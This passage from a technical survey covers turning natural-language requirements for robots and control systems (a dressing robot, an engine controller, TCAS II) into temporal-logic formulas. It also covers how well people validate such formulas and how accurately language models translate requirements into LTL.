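6. The formalisers revise the requirements and return to the experts where necessary. They keep a link from each formula to the original sentence and its hazard.

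Both checks in step 5 are necessary. A domain expert who reads "Upon loss of user tracking" as ordinary English may approve it without noticing that the requirement lets the robot move again one step later. A FRET expert would notice, but would not know whether that movement is dangerous or whether the robot needs to move to slacken a caught sleeve.

### The dressing robot: from 146 requirements to 117

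The requirements for the dressing robot came from the hazard analysis by Delgado Bellamy and colleagues. Some concern mistakes a user might make at a particular stage of dressing, and others mistakes that could happen at any stage. For the robot's own failures, the analysts worked through five prompts for each function: it does not happen, it happens when it should not, it happens early, it happens late, or it produces the wrong value.

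This method generates many near-duplicates, because different hazards often call for the same response. In the set that Chakraborty and colleagues formalised, the number of requirements fell from 146 to 117. Almost half of that reduction came from requirements on what the robot can do and what authority the user keeps, which fell from 34 to 20. Safety requirements fell only from 48 to 42. The total of 117 may be slightly too high, because it adds the counts for six categories, and three formulas occur in more than one.

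The formalisation took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with the domain expert about unclear requirements, or about four minutes per original requirement. This excludes any time the expert spent reading and checking alone. Some answers took more work to apply than to obtain. Five requirements contain the same two-stage recovery from a failure, and the researchers had to edit it repeatedly as they clarified the wording. An extension called Mu-FRET lets one requirement reuse part of another, but they had not yet tried it here.

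Requirement S17 shows how much can change on the way. It covers a user who obstructs the robot's path, and it is the one that lists tracking, a warning at a boundary "and/or" an emergency stop. After discussion, the researchers split it into three:

- S17_a: if there is a potential collision, the robot pauses its movement and reminds the user to keep still.
- S17_b: the robot tracks the user and warns them if they move outside its operating range.
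- S17_c: if the robot detects a risk of collision with the user, it provides an emergency stop.

The split removes the "and/or", because the robot must now meet all three requirements. It also changes the boundary to the robot's operating range and adds the pause and the reminder in S17_a, which are not in the original recommendation. The new requirements leave unclear how a "potential collision", which calls for a pause, differs from a "risk of collision", which calls for an emergency stop. Unless the two terms have different thresholds, both responses apply at once.

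S11 came from another stage of dressing, in which the user gets in the way of the robot's hand. It recommends that the robot pause if the user moves while close to it. The researchers gave S11 and S17_a the same FRETISH sentence: "When *potential collision detected* Robot shall immediately satisfy *trajectory paused* and *user reminder issued*." They counted this as one unique requirement but kept both records so that a safety assessor can trace the formula to either hazard.

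The merged version of S11 is stricter than the original because it adds a reminder, but weaker because it applies only when the robot detects a potential collision. A user who shifts in their seat next to the gripper, without moving towards it, would have triggered the original recommendation but might not trigger the formula. The domain expert may have intended this, but without a record of the reason, a later reader cannot tell whether the change was deliberate.

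The study covers a single robot, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not claim that its patterns hold for others. They also did not systematically record how many clarifications were needed or how they changed the first drafts. The study gives good examples of what an expert contributes, but it cannot show what share of the formulas would have been wrong without the expert's help.

### The engine controller: from 14 requirements to 42

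Formalisation made the set of engine requirements longer. The company supplied 14 sentences, 12 of which follow the same template: under one of three kinds of trouble (sensor faults, mechanical fatigue or unlikely hazards), whether or not the pilot is changing the thrust, the controller must either meet its control objectives or stay within its operating limits. The other two are about switching modes.

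The engine team, Farrell and colleagues, translated the 14 sentences almost word for word, then added 28 more detailed requirements beneath them, for a total of 42. The company supplied 20 test cases, and the team met with its scientists for an hour every month for ten months, and more often when necessary. Much of the new detail came from these discussions rather than existing documents, and the researchers found they had misunderstood some of the original text.

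The text introduced settling time, overshoot and steady-state error with "e.g.", as examples of "control objectives", but the company said that these were the only three that mattered here. In another case, the text didn't say when the obligation starts and stops. It starts when the difference between a sensor reading and its reference value exceeds one limit, and stops when the difference falls below another. The company also wanted separate requirements for mode changes caused by the pilot and those caused by external factors, although the controller has to change mode in both cases.

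The company's scientists checked the detailed requirements for errors and omissions, but parts of the published versions are still puzzling. One test case for sensor faults describes a reading that deviates from its nominal value by *at most* R per cent. The corresponding formula covers the readings that the test case excludes, those *more than* R above or below nominal, and treats R as an amount instead of a percentage. The same requirement's condition includes a measured thrust of V1, while its response requires a measured thrust of V2 at every step from the trigger until the difference is small enough. Read literally, the formula requires the thrust to have both values at the trigger step when a sensor has failed completely. The engineers meant that the thrust should change from V1 to V2, and the paper acknowledges that the notation does not make this obvious.

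The company's scientists told Farrell and colleagues that FRET was useful because it made them work out what the English sentences meant. These scientists already knew other formal tools, so their opinion is weak evidence of how well a physiotherapist could use it.

How much an expert has to add depends on what the text already includes. In the later review of four cases, Farrell and colleagues report that only four of the 42 engine requirements refer to a mode, because the company's text named the modes without stating when to switch between them. The ventilator's documentation included a diagram of its modes, and 72 of the ventilator's 121 formalised requirements refer to a mode. Even with this documentation, the researchers could not express some of the 142 original ventilator requirements in FRETISH, and the documents did not explain how some requirements depended on others.

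In *Sharper Specs for Smarter Drones*, Sheridan, Becker and colleagues (2025) went through four versions of the requirements for a tilt-rotor drone, an aircraft whose rotors swivel between lifting it and driving it forwards, incorporating newly elicited information from version to version. They wanted formulas that a program could check during flight, so every proposition had to correspond to something the program could observe. With only one expert meeting, a project would have had to stop at an early draft.

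### What people want a robot to explain

Some requirements concern what a robot must tell people about its decisions. The people who receive these explanations are experts too, because an engineer who understands the robot well may still not know which facts an operator needs.

In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) consider this problem for workplaces such as nuclear sites and recommend consulting representative samples of all the system's stakeholders. They also describe earlier work in which researchers presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios from safety-critical nuclear settings, asked what they would want to know, and compared their answers with the way people explain things to one another.

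A scenario gives people something definite to react to. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail can overload operators and delay their decisions at a critical moment, even when nothing has gone wrong. A general question could miss this, because most people will probably say yes when asked whether a robot should explain itself, and an engineer might then write "The robot shall explain every decision." A scenario in which the robot has just stopped beside a radioactive source can show which fact the operator needs at once and which can wait. Scenarios reveal little about situations the researchers did not think to include, and 16 people are too few to establish how needs differ between, say, operators and safety inspectors.

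Evidence on the best way to ask is limited. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2025) compared interviews, focus groups and surveys. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) reports that interviews were the most efficient, but notes that the comparison did not include observing people at work or designing the system with them. It also cites agricultural research in which the detail people needed varied with their age, experience of technology and confidence in using digital systems. A single length requirement for all explanations is therefore hard to defend. "At most ten words" might suit a surgeon putting on a gown but frustrate someone using the robot for the first time.

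### Lawyers, ethicists and clinicians

Engineers usually ask what the robot should do, whereas lawyers, ethicists and clinicians are more likely to ask about exceptions. SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, let these experts state the exceptions explicitly. A rule has a trigger, a response and often a deadline, followed by any number of "unless" clauses. A program can translate the rule into a formal language and check it for conflicts with other rules.

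A rule for the dressing robot might be: "When the user says stop, the robot holds still within 1 second, unless the garment covers the user's face, in which case it removes the garment within 5 seconds, unless the user is in pain, in which case it holds still and calls a carer within 5 seconds."

An ethicist might have supplied the main part of the rule, because a user who withdraws consent should not have to wait. A nurse might have added the exception for a covered face, and a physiotherapist the one for pain. Later exceptions take priority over earlier ones, so if the user is in pain and has a jumper over their face, the robot holds still and leaves the jumper there. If the order were reversed, the robot would pull the jumper off someone in pain. Each expert may have given sensible advice, but none has considered this combination. A program can list such combinations and show what the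 rule requires in each. The experts then have to meet and decide what the robot should do in those cases.

Writing the exceptions down also reveals missing propositions. "In pain" could mean that the user reports pain, that the force on an arm exceeds a limit, or that a camera detects a grimace. A clinician may prefer one of the last two because some users cannot speak, while an ethicist may object to filming a half-dressed person's face. Clinicians have also written rules for other systems, including DAISY, which supports hospital triage decisions.

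Lawyers have already refined the text of traffic law, but it still has many gaps. In a typical case, researchers had to decide when a following driver counts as "endangered" under the German overtaking rules. Such vague words are useful in law because a court can judge the particular case afterwards, but a vehicle needs a threshold in advance. Whoever chooses that threshold is interpreting the law, and a lawyer can advise on the choice but cannot promise that a court will agree. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes a research programme that instead aims to build traffic agents that can resolve conflicts between ambiguous rules and competing goals while driving.

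The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea contain both exact and inexact rules. One vessel is overtaking another if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the line that runs straight out from the other's side. A formaliser can turn this directly into an inequality. Another rule requires a vessel to take avoiding action "in ample time", so a mariner has to decide what to measure and how much is enough. If the formula requires action at three nautical miles, two ships closing at 30 knots have six minutes left, while two closing at 10 knots have 18. A limit in minutes avoids this difference, but it depends on an estimate of speed and course that may change.

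Under the rules for crossing motor vessels, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear, and the other must hold its course and speed. The second vessel *may* act once it becomes apparent that the first is not giving way, and it *must* act once the first can no longer prevent the collision alone. Engineers can estimate when the second vessel must act from how quickly the ships turn and stop. But an experienced officer would have to explain what makes a failure to give way "apparent", because this depends on what competent crews normally do and how early they do it.

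These regulations also cover uncertainty. A vessel in any doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is. Other requirements could include a similar rule. For example, the dressing robot could treat the user as lost whenever it is unclear whether it has lost them. The formula would then need a proposition for doubt, and the tracker would have to report how certain its tracking is.

### Knowledge that experts do not mention, and disagreement

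Experts leave out tacit knowledge, which they use without thinking to mention. The start and stop conditions in the engine requirements are probably an example, since the company's scientists could explain them in a meeting but had not put them in the text. Asking "Have you left anything out?" rarely helps, because experts don't notice the omission. It helps more to look at specific material such as test cases. The requirements did not define a sensor fault, but the company's test cases did, because a test has to state what the sensor reads.

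Running a system can also show that assumptions about it were wrong. One of the four cases in the later review is a robotic arm that has to grasp spent rocket stages in orbit. Its developers had almost finished the system before anyone formalised detailed requirements, so the researchers modelled its architecture, then wrote 20 requirements with FRET. They generated monitors from these requirements and ran the monitors in simulation and on a physical test bed. This revealed mistakes in the requirements, which the researchers corrected. According to the workshop report, some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation also ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

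Experts may disagree because they use a word differently. If one physiotherapist counts a user as "stable" when seated and another only when both feet are flat on the floor, the formaliser can define two propositions and ask which one applies to each requirement. Other disagreements are about priorities. A safety engineer may want the robot to stop whenever it is unsure, while a user may prefer an occasional tug to spending half an hour getting into a cardigan. More precise wording can clarify this kind of disagreement but not settle it, so the project needs someone with the authority to decide. The team can record the decision and the objection to it in FRET's rationale field for the requirement.

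Experts do not always have to agree on a number before engineers can check a design. If one expert wants a response deadline of 20 seconds and another wants 30, engineers can check the design against both. A robot that always responds within 10 seconds meets both deadlines. If a robot takes 25 seconds, the project team has to settle the dispute before it can say whether the robot passes.

The dressing study could not reveal disagreements of this kind, because it relied on one domain expert. The 30-second deadline and the 0.9 probability of detecting collisions came from that person's experience of laboratory experiments. These figures are probably better than a formaliser's guess, but people who volunteer for a laboratory trial may be fitter and more patient than those who will depend on the robot at home. The FRET expert's check would not catch this problem, since a correctly written formula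 can still contain the wrong number. The engine team consulted several scientists, but all of them worked for the company that had written the original text.

The most direct remedy would be for a second domain expert to fill the same gaps without seeing the first one's answers. Neither the dressing study nor the engine study tried this, so nobody knows how much their thresholds depend on which experts took part. Luckcuck and colleagues also mention a study that involved users in designing a socially assistive robot, and its participants accepted the system more readily afterwards. However, acceptance is a weak test of a safety requirement, because users can grow comfortable with a robot whose force limit is too high.

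## Whether the formula says what the expert meant

A program can check that a requirement is grammatical and search for conflicts between requirements, but it cannot check a requirement against what the expert wanted, because the requirement is its only record of that. A formula can therefore pass every automatic check and still permit behaviour the expert would never accept. As Chakraborty and colleagues put it, "a syntactically valid formal requirement is not necessarily a correct requirement." Someone who knows the task has to find the error, either by reading the requirement or by looking at the behaviour it allows.

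### A garment that slips off

Requirement R77 is the one that illustrated the release operator earlier: the dressing task "is only completed when it has been performed correctly". The FRETISH version is "Robot shall before *dressing complete* satisfy *correct dressing performed*." With D for *dressing complete* and C for *correct dressing performed*, FRET generates:

C R ¬D

The formula forbids D up to and including the first step at which C is true, and requires nothing after that. Suppose the robot puts a jacket on the user correctly at step 2, the jacket slips off the user's shoulders at step 3, and the robot declares the task complete at step 4, after which that last state repeats forever.

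| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: the jacket is on correctly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: the task is complete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This trace satisfies the formula because C was true once before D became true. If the trace covers a surgeon's whole shift, the formula also allows the robot to fit one gown correctly in the morning and then declare every later garment complete without picking it up.

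Chakraborty and colleagues explain R77 as requiring correct dressing to have occurred before completion, and the formula does express that. Their domain expert and their FRET expert both checked it. But most people who ask for a robot that finishes only when the job is done properly would expect the jacket to be on at the end. A formula that requires this is:

G(D → C)

It means that at every step, if the task is complete, the jacket is on correctly. The trace above violates it at step 4. In FRETISH, it would be "Whenever *dressing complete* Robot shall immediately satisfy *correct dressing performed*."

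This version has a problem of its own if D stays true once the robot has finished. The jacket then has to stay on for ever, and a user who gets warm and takes it off puts the robot in violation. Replacing "whenever" with "upon" solves this, because the formula then checks the jacket only at the step when D becomes true:

G((¬D ∧ X D) → X C) ∧ (D → C)

The trace violates this formula too, and the user can take the jacket off later.

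Both corrections work only if the engineer defines C as something like "the jacket is on correctly now" and the tracker keeps checking it. The name *correct dressing performed* could also refer to a flag that the software sets when the jacket goes on and never clears. C would then still be true at steps 3 and 4, and the trace would satisfy all three formulas.

### How well people read temporal logic

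*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports the first large study of how people misunderstand LTL. The study began after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and an audience that knew something about the logic did not notice. The team then tested students and researchers over two years. In the first round, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote and answered questions, which the team used to design three later rounds. Participants in those rounds translated short formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. The table gives the share of wrong translations.

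| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", so that the requirement applied only to the first step of the run. With "until", half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 forgot that the second event must happen.

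Some students also assumed that a fact stays as it is unless the formula mentions a change, but LTL has no such rule. This assumption would also make R77 look correct, since a reader who pictures a jacket going on will probably picture it staying on.

People scored better at reading formulas than at writing them, which seems encouraging for domain experts, who mostly read. However, a person can translate "red until green" as "red is on until green is on" without knowing what happens if green never comes on, which is partly why Greenman and colleagues added the questions about traces. Their formulas were also short and described simple things, such as three coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive.

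In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) set a task closer to validation. They showed 62 adults a grid for a game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game for blue. If they thought it was invalid, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plan that met it would lose. Each person judged 30 cases, and better scores earned more money.

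The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would score about 50% on average. Participants did tend to answer "valid". They were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong more often than right when it allowed blue to lose.

Siu and colleagues suspect that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. Someone who checks R77 by imagining an ordinary dressing session would make the same mistake. They would see that the formula permits a session that goes well, and stop before considering one in which the jacket falls off.

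The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew more about formal methods scored higher on average, though the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants in the most experienced group were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a specialist's confidence may not be a good guide to whether they are right.

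The 45% is not an estimate of how well a physiotherapist would do with dressing requirements. The game was new to every participant, whereas a physiotherapist has often seen sleeves slip. Participants also had to reason about possible moves on a board, so some of their errors may have come from the game and not from reading the specification. But real specifications are larger than those in the study, and a domain expert may have to check more than a hundred.

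Siu and colleagues found a similar tendency to say yes when they reanalysed the trace questions from Greenman's study. People had more trouble recognising traces that violated a formula than traces that satisfied it. Siu and colleagues also cite experiments by Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in Z, an older specification language, fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

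Teaching has not solved the problem so far. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) used active learning, a standard teaching method, to try to make people better at validating STL specifications. Their title, "STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)", suggests that validation remained difficult.

### Aids for the reader

Several tools show the meaning of a formula in another form. For R77, each aid would reveal the slipped jacket to a different degree.

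| Aid | What the reader would see for R77 | Does the slip show? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | A period before correct dressing in which completion is forbidden | Only as blank space afterwards |
| Simulated trace | Whether a trace entered by the reader satisfies the formula | If the reader thinks of entering it |
| Accepted and rejected examples | Traces chosen by a program | If the program chooses one where the jacket comes off |
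| Paraphrase | "Correct dressing must happen before the task is complete." | No |
| Timeline picture | "Not complete" up to correct dressing, then "anything" | Yes, if the reader asks what "anything" includes |

FRET offers three of these aids. According to Giannakopoulou and colleagues, it explains each requirement in English and draws a diagram, in which a grey box marks the period when a mode is active and a green band marks the steps where the response must hold. Its simulator shows each proposition as a line that is high or low over time. The user changes the lines, and a model checker works out whether the requirement holds. The developers built these aids because they consider temporal requirements easy to get wrong, but they do not report testing whether the aids reduce readers' mistakes. Scott-Brown and Papachristodoulou (2017), in *Visualization of Temporal Logic Specifications*,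 link symbols, text and a diagram of the same specification, and add an example trajectory that satisfies it.

With a simulator, the reader has to think of the dangerous case. Given two candidate formulas, a program can do part of this work by searching for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. For C R ¬D and G(D → C), it might find the slipped jacket, or a trace in which the jacket first sits correctly at the same step as the robot declares completion. The second trace satisfies G(D → C) but violates FRET's formula, which requires a delay of one step. The physiotherapist can judge which behaviour is acceptable from the traces, without reading any logic. The method depends on having the right alternative among the candidates, although a program can generate some alternatives by swapping operators or adding a missing "always".

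There is some evidence that choosing between options works better than checking a single one, but it comes from ordinary programs. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a tool that works out which program a user wants by asking multiple-choice questions. In its study of 18 computer science students, participants answered these questions significantly more accurately than questions about a program's inputs and outputs, in about the same time. For temporal logic, Siu and colleagues similarly suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, so that they cannot simply agree with the one in front of them. They also recommend showing example runs.

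Rejected examples may be as useful as accepted ones. Under one formula in Greenman's study, whenever a red light is on, it must be off one step later and on again two steps later. Several people translated this as "red blinks forever", but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues think people might have avoided this mistake if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

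Paraphrases are easy to read, but they can hide errors in a formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had language models write an explanation next to each formula they produced. One requirement permits a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula permitted the override if neither condition holds, but did not forbid it when one of them does. The paraphrase "The override is permitted when neither condition holds" sounds right because people tend to hear "when" as "only when". The error in R77 also involved the word "only".

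Whether a paraphrase matches the formula depends on how the tool produces it. FRET takes both from the same stored combination of fields, so they should agree. A language model could write an accurate paraphrase of the English requirement beside a formula that means something else.

Newcomb and Ochoa found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult formulas but did not think they would always be enough for a non-expert. They recommend adding pictures from ltl2timeline, a program that turns an LTL formula into a timeline. A timeline can show at a glance that R77 stops constraining the robot after the first correct dressing. Their experiment measured the quality of the formulas, not how many errors a non-expert would catch with a timeline.

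### The collision-avoidance specification that pilots reviewed

The best evidence that domain experts can review a formal specification comes from TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. In 1981, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop it. Its standards document, a mixture of English and pseudocode, went through six extensive revisions after 1983 to correct errors or improve the text. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) reports that the document described the system and software design, and that the lack of real requirements made certification difficult.

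In 1990, a committee from industry and government began writing the TCAS requirements in English. Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, started a formal specification of the same system as a research experiment. The committee later abandoned the English version and adopted the formal one as the official specification. Teaching slides titled *TCAS specification* give its length as about 400 pages.

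The specification used state machines, which describe a system as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. Leveson and colleagues developed the specification language while FAA staff, pilots, airline representatives and manufacturers commented on drafts. Most of these reviewers were not computer scientists. The researchers wanted the specification to match how aviation experts already thought about the problem, so they described the states of the aircraft and its surroundings and left out how the software would compute its answers. Reviewers who have to work through the software design first find it harder to compare the specification with what happens in the air.

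Experts who knew little or nothing about software read the specification and found errors in it. Britt (1994), of the research organisation MITRE, also reported that the specification had improved product review, certification and functional testing.

These results show that pilots and regulators can do useful work on a formal specification of realistic size, but we don't know how many errors the reviewers missed, or whether they would have found as many in the abandoned English version. TCAS II had also been in development for about ten years, and the researchers worked largely from existing pseudocode, so the reviewers had firm ideas about what the system should do. A physiotherapist reviewing a specification for a dressing robot might not have that advantage, because few people yet know what such a robot should do in every situation.

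A specification of behaviour also may not record the reason for each rule. In *Experiences from specifying the TCAS II requirements using RSML*, a later review of the project, Heimdahl, Leveson and Reese (1998) name recording and tracing intent as an area they went on to develop. If the record for R77 included the reason "so that the user does not leave with the jacket half off", a reviewer would be more likely to notice that the formula allows the user to do so.

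### Raw logic or structured language

Researchers often say that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors. They recommend that researchers stop calling formal specifications inherently interpretable. The evidence supports this recommendation. Many readers can misunderstand a specification even when each of its sentences has exactly one meaning.

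One could reasonably reply that nobody should give domain experts raw logic. Experts can read FRETISH, or a notation designed for their field, and leave the formulas to programs. The TCAS II review supports this. Structured language also prevents some common writing errors. For example, FRET inserts "always" where the meaning of the fields calls for it, so the writer cannot forget it.

The experiment with indented English text does not refute this reply, because the text was a piece-by-piece translation of formulas with 17 to 49 symbols, whereas a FRETISH requirement is usually a single sentence. The experiment does show that unfamiliar symbols are only part of the difficulty.

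The dressing requirements are a better reason for doubt. R77 reads naturally in FRETISH, and so does the lost-user requirement, although its "upon" lets the robot move again after one step. Readers who see an unfamiliar symbol know they might need help, but they assume they know what "before" means. Greenman and colleagues found that students misunderstood a logic that used "after" for "in the next state", and the researchers' data suggest that renaming it "next state" helped.

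Structured language is therefore probably a better starting point than raw logic, but an expert's approval of a FRETISH sentence is still weak evidence that the formula is right. The evidence would be stronger if the expert had also judged several traces, including some that the formula rejects and some where the task goes wrong after a good start. A direct test, which none of the studies above ran, would be to plant errors like the one in R77 among real requirements, give one group of physiotherapists the FRETISH alone and another group the FRETISH with such traces, and count how many errors each group finds.

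## Translating requirements with language models

Two researchers drafted the dressing robot's FRETISH requirements by hand over ten weeks. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can draft a temporal-logic formula in seconds. The engineer writes an instruction, or prompt, which often includes a few example requirements with their formulas, and adds the new requirement. The model then continues the text with a formula for it.

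Programs translated requirements before language models were used for the task. ARSENAL (2014) extracted LTL formulas and a model of the system from ordinary English. Many early translators relied on hand-written rules, which worked in narrow domains but were hard to extend. In nl2spec (2023), a language model lists which part of the formula each phrase produced, so the user can correct one part without rewriting the rest. On a set of 36 hard sentences, nl2spec with OpenAI's Codex model translated 44% correctly without help and 86% with a user's corrections.

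### One requirement, step by step

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, first asked GPT-4o to translate 112 aerospace requirements directly into formulas. It found 98.5% of the propositions the formulas needed but got only 49 of the formulas right. They concluded that the model was good at picking out facts but bad at combining them. Their system, Req2LTL, therefore uses the model only to break each requirement into parts, and a conventional program assembles the formula.

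Suppose the requirement is "In arm-insertion mode, if the robot loses track of the user, it shall keep its arms still unless the user confirms a restart." Req2LTL would handle it roughly like this:

1. **Find the scope.** The model separates "In arm-insertion mode" from the rest. Everything else now falls under "always, if the robot is in arm-insertion mode, then …".
2. **Split the sentence.** "If" separates the loss of tracking from the required behaviour. "Unless" splits that behaviour into still arms and a confirmed restart, and the model records the link between them as "until". It continues until no piece contains another operator.
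3. **Name the propositions.** The model describes each piece with up to four fields: component, variable, relation and value. The loss of tracking might become *tracker*, *status*, =, *lost*.
4. **Fill the intermediate structure.** The model outputs the pieces as a tree, with "always" at the top and the propositions at the ends of the branches.
5. **Check the tree.** A program checks, for example, that "always" has one branch below it and "until" has two. It reports any error with a suggested fix. An engineer can also view the tree as a diagram and edit it.
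6. **Generate the formula.** Fixed rules turn the tree into LTL, starting from the ends of the branches.

With I for insertion mode, L for tracking lost, S for arms still and C for restart confirmed, the result is:

G(I → (L → (S U C)))

The fixed rules guarantee a grammatical formula, but this one has two faults. "Until" requires the restart to happen eventually, so a robot that holds still forever while the user says nothing violates the formula. The obligation to hold still also continues after arm-insertion mode ends, whereas a FRETISH requirement scoped to that mode would end with it. The program in step 5 would accept the tree because neither fault makes it ungrammatical.

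Req2LTL translates each requirement separately. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) also checks whole sets of requirements. It uses small models that a company can run on its own computers, so the company need not send confidential requirements to an outside service. The system looks up similar sentences among 137 stored translations and adds them to the prompt. While the model writes, a second program blocks symbols that would break the grammar of LTL. A parser then checks the result and returns any errors to the model for repair.

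Once the formulas are grammatical, a consistency checker searches for a trace that satisfies all of them. If there is none, the checker identifies a group of conflicting formulas. LTLGuard shows this group to the engineer and returns it to the model, which tries to remove the conflict.

In one test, the requirements were that every request must be granted, that requests will not be granted, and that some request will be made. The checker correctly found a conflict. When the researchers reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "there is never a request". The checker again reported a conflict, this time between the mistranslation and the third requirement. Without the third requirement, the checker would not have caught the error, because a system that never receives a request would satisfy the other two formulas.

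Automatic repair is risky when the original requirements themselves conflict, because the model can remove the conflict by changing the meaning of one requirement. The engineer should see the conflict first and decide which requirement to change.

### Three measures of quality

A formula has valid syntax if a program can parse it. It is equivalent to a reference formula if exactly the same traces satisfy both. It agrees with the stakeholder's intent if it accepts the behaviour the stakeholder wants and rejects the rest.

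Valid syntax does not guarantee a correct translation. With all of LTLGuard's components switched on, the small model Mistral-7B produced valid syntax for 92.8% of sentences, but only 38.5% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference. Even a formula that matches the reference can be wrong for the stakeholder. If both express "in a timely manner" as "eventually", the model's formula is scored as correct even though it sets no deadline.

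Reference formulas can be questionable. Under one of Ma and colleagues' requirements, a navigation system must average the readings of two modules "unless" it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Their reference formula uses "until", so a craft that flies its whole mission on two modules violates it, although the English allows this. In Andresel and colleagues' data, the reference for "The system shall eventually reach a safe state" requires the system to return to a safe state again and again. Their translation system produced a formula that requires reaching a safe state only once, and this was scored as incorrect although it is at least as natural a reading.

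Andresel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully score the meaning of a translation, because an ambiguous sentence has no authoritative answer. When they rescored the nl2spec sentences and accepted other plausible readings, their system's result rose from 50.0% to 63.9%, a difference of five sentences out of 36.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The table gives the main results, including those for ConformalNL2LTL (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system that requests help when its translation is uncertain.

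| Study | Models | Material | Valid syntax | Correct meaning | Judged against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o | 112 aerospace requirements | 100% | 88.4% | Reference formulas by engineers and logic specialists |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 70 sentences | 97.1% | 78.6% | Reference formulas |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 36 hard sentences from nl2spec | 97.2% | 50.0% | Reference formulas |
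| Newcomb and Ochoa | Six, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 15 requirements, 450 formulas | No separate score | 63–83% at the first attempt | The researchers' reading of each requirement |
| Sundarsingh and colleagues | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with a user | Commands to a mobile robot | No separate score | 99.2% | The researchers' reference formulas |

The percentages are not a reliable ranking of the systems, because the sentences differ so much in difficulty. They do suggest that syntax is now a minor problem. Newcomb and Ochoa found only two syntax faults in 450 formulas, but 32 cases where part of the requirement was missing and 23 where a formula could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

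None of the four studies asked the people who wrote the requirements, or who would use the system, whether each formula matched what they wanted. Ma and colleagues came closest. Two people from a team of aerospace engineers and formal-methods researchers translated each requirement independently, the team discussed any differences, and a senior engineer reviewed the results. But the data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. The researchers also left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as "within 30 seconds", which plain LTL cannot express, so the 88.4% does not cover them.

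LTLGuard's score depends strongly on its stored examples. Fifteen of the 36 hard sentences had the same form as an example in its collection. The system got 75.0% right with those examples and 50.0% without them. A company whose requirements follow a few patterns could benefit from stored examples, but they also carry over choices someone made earlier.

One test sentence had the form "Whenever *a* and *b* do not hold, *c* holds eventually." For a dressing robot, this might be "Whenever the camera and the microphone do not work, the robot eventually stops." If only the camera fails, one reading requires a stop and the other does not. Andresel and colleagues found that changing the stored example changed which reading the model produced. An engineer who reuses a collection from another project should therefore check which reading its examples use for such sentences.

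In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, how hard a requirement looked was often a poor guide to how well the models translated it. All six models correctly translated a long requirement about retrying a failed call every time, because its conditions mapped directly onto "if" and "until". But only 27% of first attempts were correct for a short requirement that lets only the person who started a call talk while everyone else listens. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. A requirement that lets a carer stop a dressing robot but only the user restart it has a similar structure.

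More attempts did not always help. For the manual override requirement discussed earlier, only a third of the models produced a correct formula in any of five attempts. Agreement between attempts is also not a reliable sign that a formula is correct. GPT 5.2 had the best score on the first attempt, but its formulas varied the most between attempts, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways.

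The models also produced awkward propositions. Some defined *connection unsuccessful* as a separate fact instead of writing "not *connection successful*", so a checker would allow both to be true at once. Inconsistent names across many requirements can also hide conflicts. If one formula uses *motion stopped* and another uses *arms still*, the checker treats them as unrelated. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a fixed list of propositions, although someone has to write that list.

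GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there are now newer models than even those in the August 2026 study. The scores therefore probably understate what current models can do, especially on purely logical errors such as the override.

### What the 99% guarantee covers

ConformalNL2LTL lets the user choose a target success rate, such as 99%. The system builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it asks GPT-4o the same question ten times and uses the share of identical answers as a measure of confidence. This measure is unreliable on its own, because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

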